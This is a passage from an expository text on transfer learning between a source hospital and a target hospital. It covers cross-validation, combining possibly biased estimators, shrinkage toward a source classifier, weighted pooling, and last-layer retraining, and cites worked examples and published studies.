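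Cross-validation lets B use all 60 labeled patients for both training and testing. With five parts, B trains on 48 patients at a time and tests on the other 12, so each patient is tested once. After choosing a method, B retrains it on all the data. The comparison is still no more precise than a test on 60 patients, and it slightly underrates methods that depend on target labels, since each trains on only 48. Classifiers that use only A's labels aren't underrated in this way, because B can test them on all 60 patients at once.

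An even split worked well in the census experiments with 64 labels, but the best split depends on how much the classifier gains from extra labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe's two-step procedure does not need a held-out comparison, but its guarantee is weak at this sample size.

### Why a mixture can beat both samples

Using only one sample discards any information the other could add. Suppose B wants to estimate a rate, such as the share of its patients who respond to a treatment. Each of B's labels has a variance of 0.25. A's sample is so large that its sampling noise is negligible, but A's rate differs from B's by 0.1.

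The mean squared error is 0.1² = 0.010 for A's rate and 0.25/n for the average of B's n labels. The two tie at 25 labels. At 50 labels, B's average has an error of 0.005. Now put a share λ on A's rate and the rest on B's average:

error = λ²(0.010) + (1 − λ)²(0.005).

The best share is 0.005/(0.010 + 0.005) = 1/3, which gives an error of 0.0033. That is a third less than the error of B's average alone, even though A's rate is the worse of the two. The share does not need to be exact, since any λ between 0 and 2/3 gives a lower error than B's average.

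But B can only find the best share if it knows the bias. If the true bias is 0.2 and B uses λ = 1/3, the error rises to 0.0067, which is worse than ignoring A. B can estimate the bias by subtracting its own average from A's rate, but with 50 labels that estimate has a standard error of 0.07. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, point out that when the samples are independent, estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the original quantity. For a single quantity, no method of combining the two estimates can beat the target estimate at every level of bias.

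They study a simple rule that puts the estimated bias into the formula for the best share:

λ̂ = v / (D² + v).

Here v is the variance of B's average and D is the observed difference between the two rates. The general version also includes A's variance. The table applies the rule to the example with 50 labels, treating B's average as normally distributed. All entries are mean squared errors.

| True bias of A's rate | A alone | B alone | Best mixture | Mixture with estimated bias |
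|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.0033 | 0.0049 |
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0050 | 0.0044 | 0.0063 |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.0050 | 0.0048 | 0.0055 |

At a bias of 0.1, having to estimate the bias removes almost all of the gain. The harm is worst at intermediate biases, which are large enough to hurt but too small to detect reliably. Oberst and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where both samples were equally precise. The rule helped up to a bias of about two standard errors of the target estimate, and all but one of the methods they compared did worst between three and five standard errors. No alternative improved on both the rule's best case and its worst case. B should therefore combine the samples only if it has some reason, such as similar treatment practices, to expect a small bias.

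### Shrinking toward the source classifier

For a classifier with coefficients θ, B can create a similar mixture by minimising

(1/m) Σⱼ ℓ(f_θ(tⱼ), uⱼ) + λ‖θ − θ_source‖²

over its m labelled patients. A λ of zero gives target-only training, and a very large λ gives the source classifier. In linear regression with standardised, uncorrelated inputs, each coefficient becomes (θ_target + λ θ_source)/(1 + λ), so λ = 0.5 puts a third of the weight on the source. Reddi and colleagues' penalty has the same form, but they combined it with A's reweighted records rather than B's labels.

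This kind of mixing is more likely to help when there are several coefficients. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (2024) relates it to Stein's paradox. When estimating a Gaussian mean with at least three components, moving the sample average towards any fixed point by a suitable, data-based amount lowers the total expected squared error. The gain is larger if the point is close to the true mean. Oberst and colleagues note that this does not guarantee an improvement in any particular component. Lower squared error in the coefficients also need not mean that B misdiagnoses fewer patients.

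The penalty can also be large when the two classifiers make the same decisions. Suppose the best coefficients are (1, 1) at B and (2, 2) at A, with no intercept. Both give the same boundary, so A's classifier makes the same decision as B's for every patient, yet the coefficients are far apart. Fan and colleagues limit only the angle between the two sets of coefficients, and they contrast this assumption with earlier methods that require the difference between them to be small.

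If the hospitals differ mainly in where the cut-off belongs, as in Reeve and colleagues' example of untested patients, B can leave the intercept out of the penalty.

Fine-tuning for a few passes has a similar effect to the penalty, because training starts from the source coefficients and stops before they change much. This may partly explain why fine-tuning did well with 32 labels in the census experiments. Those experiments did not include an explicit penalty, so they are only indirect evidence for using one.

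### Pooling with a tuned source weight

Plain pooling counts every record equally. With 60 target and 100,000 source records, A's data then get 99.94% of the total weight. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, study support vector machines that average the losses within each hospital before combining them:

(1 − u) × (average loss at B) + u × (average loss at A).

The source weight u does not depend on the number of source records. To show its effect, Chen and Feng define a hospital's "local vote" at measurements x as the density of sick patients there minus the density of healthy ones. If B's vote is 0.2 and A's is −0.3, the pooled vote is 0.2 − 0.5u, which favours the right label for B as long as u is below 0.4. Under plain pooling, A's vote would override B's wherever the two were opposed and A's was more than 0.06% as strong as B's.

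Pooling can do harm even when the pooled data still favour the right label everywhere. In one of Chen and Feng's examples, the source favours the wrong label everywhere, by half the margin by which the target favours the right one. With 50 target and 1,000 source records, raising the source's weight u from 1/3 to 1/2 increases the effective sample size from 75 to 100 but cuts the pooled margin from a half to a quarter of the target's. A given excess loss on the pooled population then allows up to four times as much on the target, instead of twice as much. Above u = 2/3, the pooled data favour the wrong label everywhere, and plain pooling would set u to 0.95.

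More source data cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. For a class of problems where A's boundary may be tilted relative to B's, Chen and Feng prove that the best achievable excess error is of order

1 / [n + s² / (1/m + τ²)].

Here n and m are the numbers of target and source labels, s is the strength of the part of A's signal that agrees with B's, and τ limits the part that does not. If s = 1 and τ = 0.1, then, ignoring constants, 100 source labels are worth 50 target labels, 1,000 are worth 91, and 100,000 are worth 99.9, with an upper limit of 100 target labels for any number of source labels.

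B does not know s or τ. Chen and Feng's selector fits a model using the source, tests it on separate target data, and falls back on target-only training if the model fails the test. For a fixed number of inputs, the selector achieves the best rate up to a logarithmic factor. Even if the source is useless, it achieves the target-only rate up to the same factor. This guarantee covers only the rate, so the selector could still do worse than target-only training at 60 labels.

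Pooling usually beat target-only training in Kumagai and colleagues' experiments, but sometimes did not when the source had swapped labels. Nonnegative weights can reduce the influence of swapped labels but cannot reverse them. Chen and Feng prove that, when A's labels are systematically reversed, Gaussian support vector machines trained on the original labels can do exponentially worse than a method that flips those labels.

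### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network's last layer combines the features that earlier layers extract. Keeping the source network's features and fitting only a new last layer on the target data leaves far fewer coefficients to learn.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining a network's last layer helps. They used four datasets in which an irrelevant clue usually goes with the label. In one, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a network does badly on waterbirds photographed on land. Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer on held-out data improved accuracy on such rare groups, even when the held-out data appeared as unbalanced as the training data.

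Hill and colleagues found that retraining on held-out data helped mainly because the groups in that data were better balanced than in the training data. When the balance was the same, retraining brought no improvement over the original network. Their experiments did not support their initial suspicion that the network's features behave differently on data it has not seen.

This is encouraging for B if its patients differ from A's mainly in their mix, because its labelled sample has the right mix on average. In the earlier scanner example, refitting the last layer on B's labels could make the classifier rely on the lesion instead of the mark, provided the network had learned to recognise lesions. But Hill and colleagues had far more than 60 held-out examples. A last layer with 100 features has 101 coefficients for a yes/no diagnosis, so B would need a strong penalty on them, perhaps one that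 pulls them towards those of A's last layer.

The features may also need to change, which may be why fine-tuning only the last layers did poorly in Tranchellini and colleagues' sepsis study.
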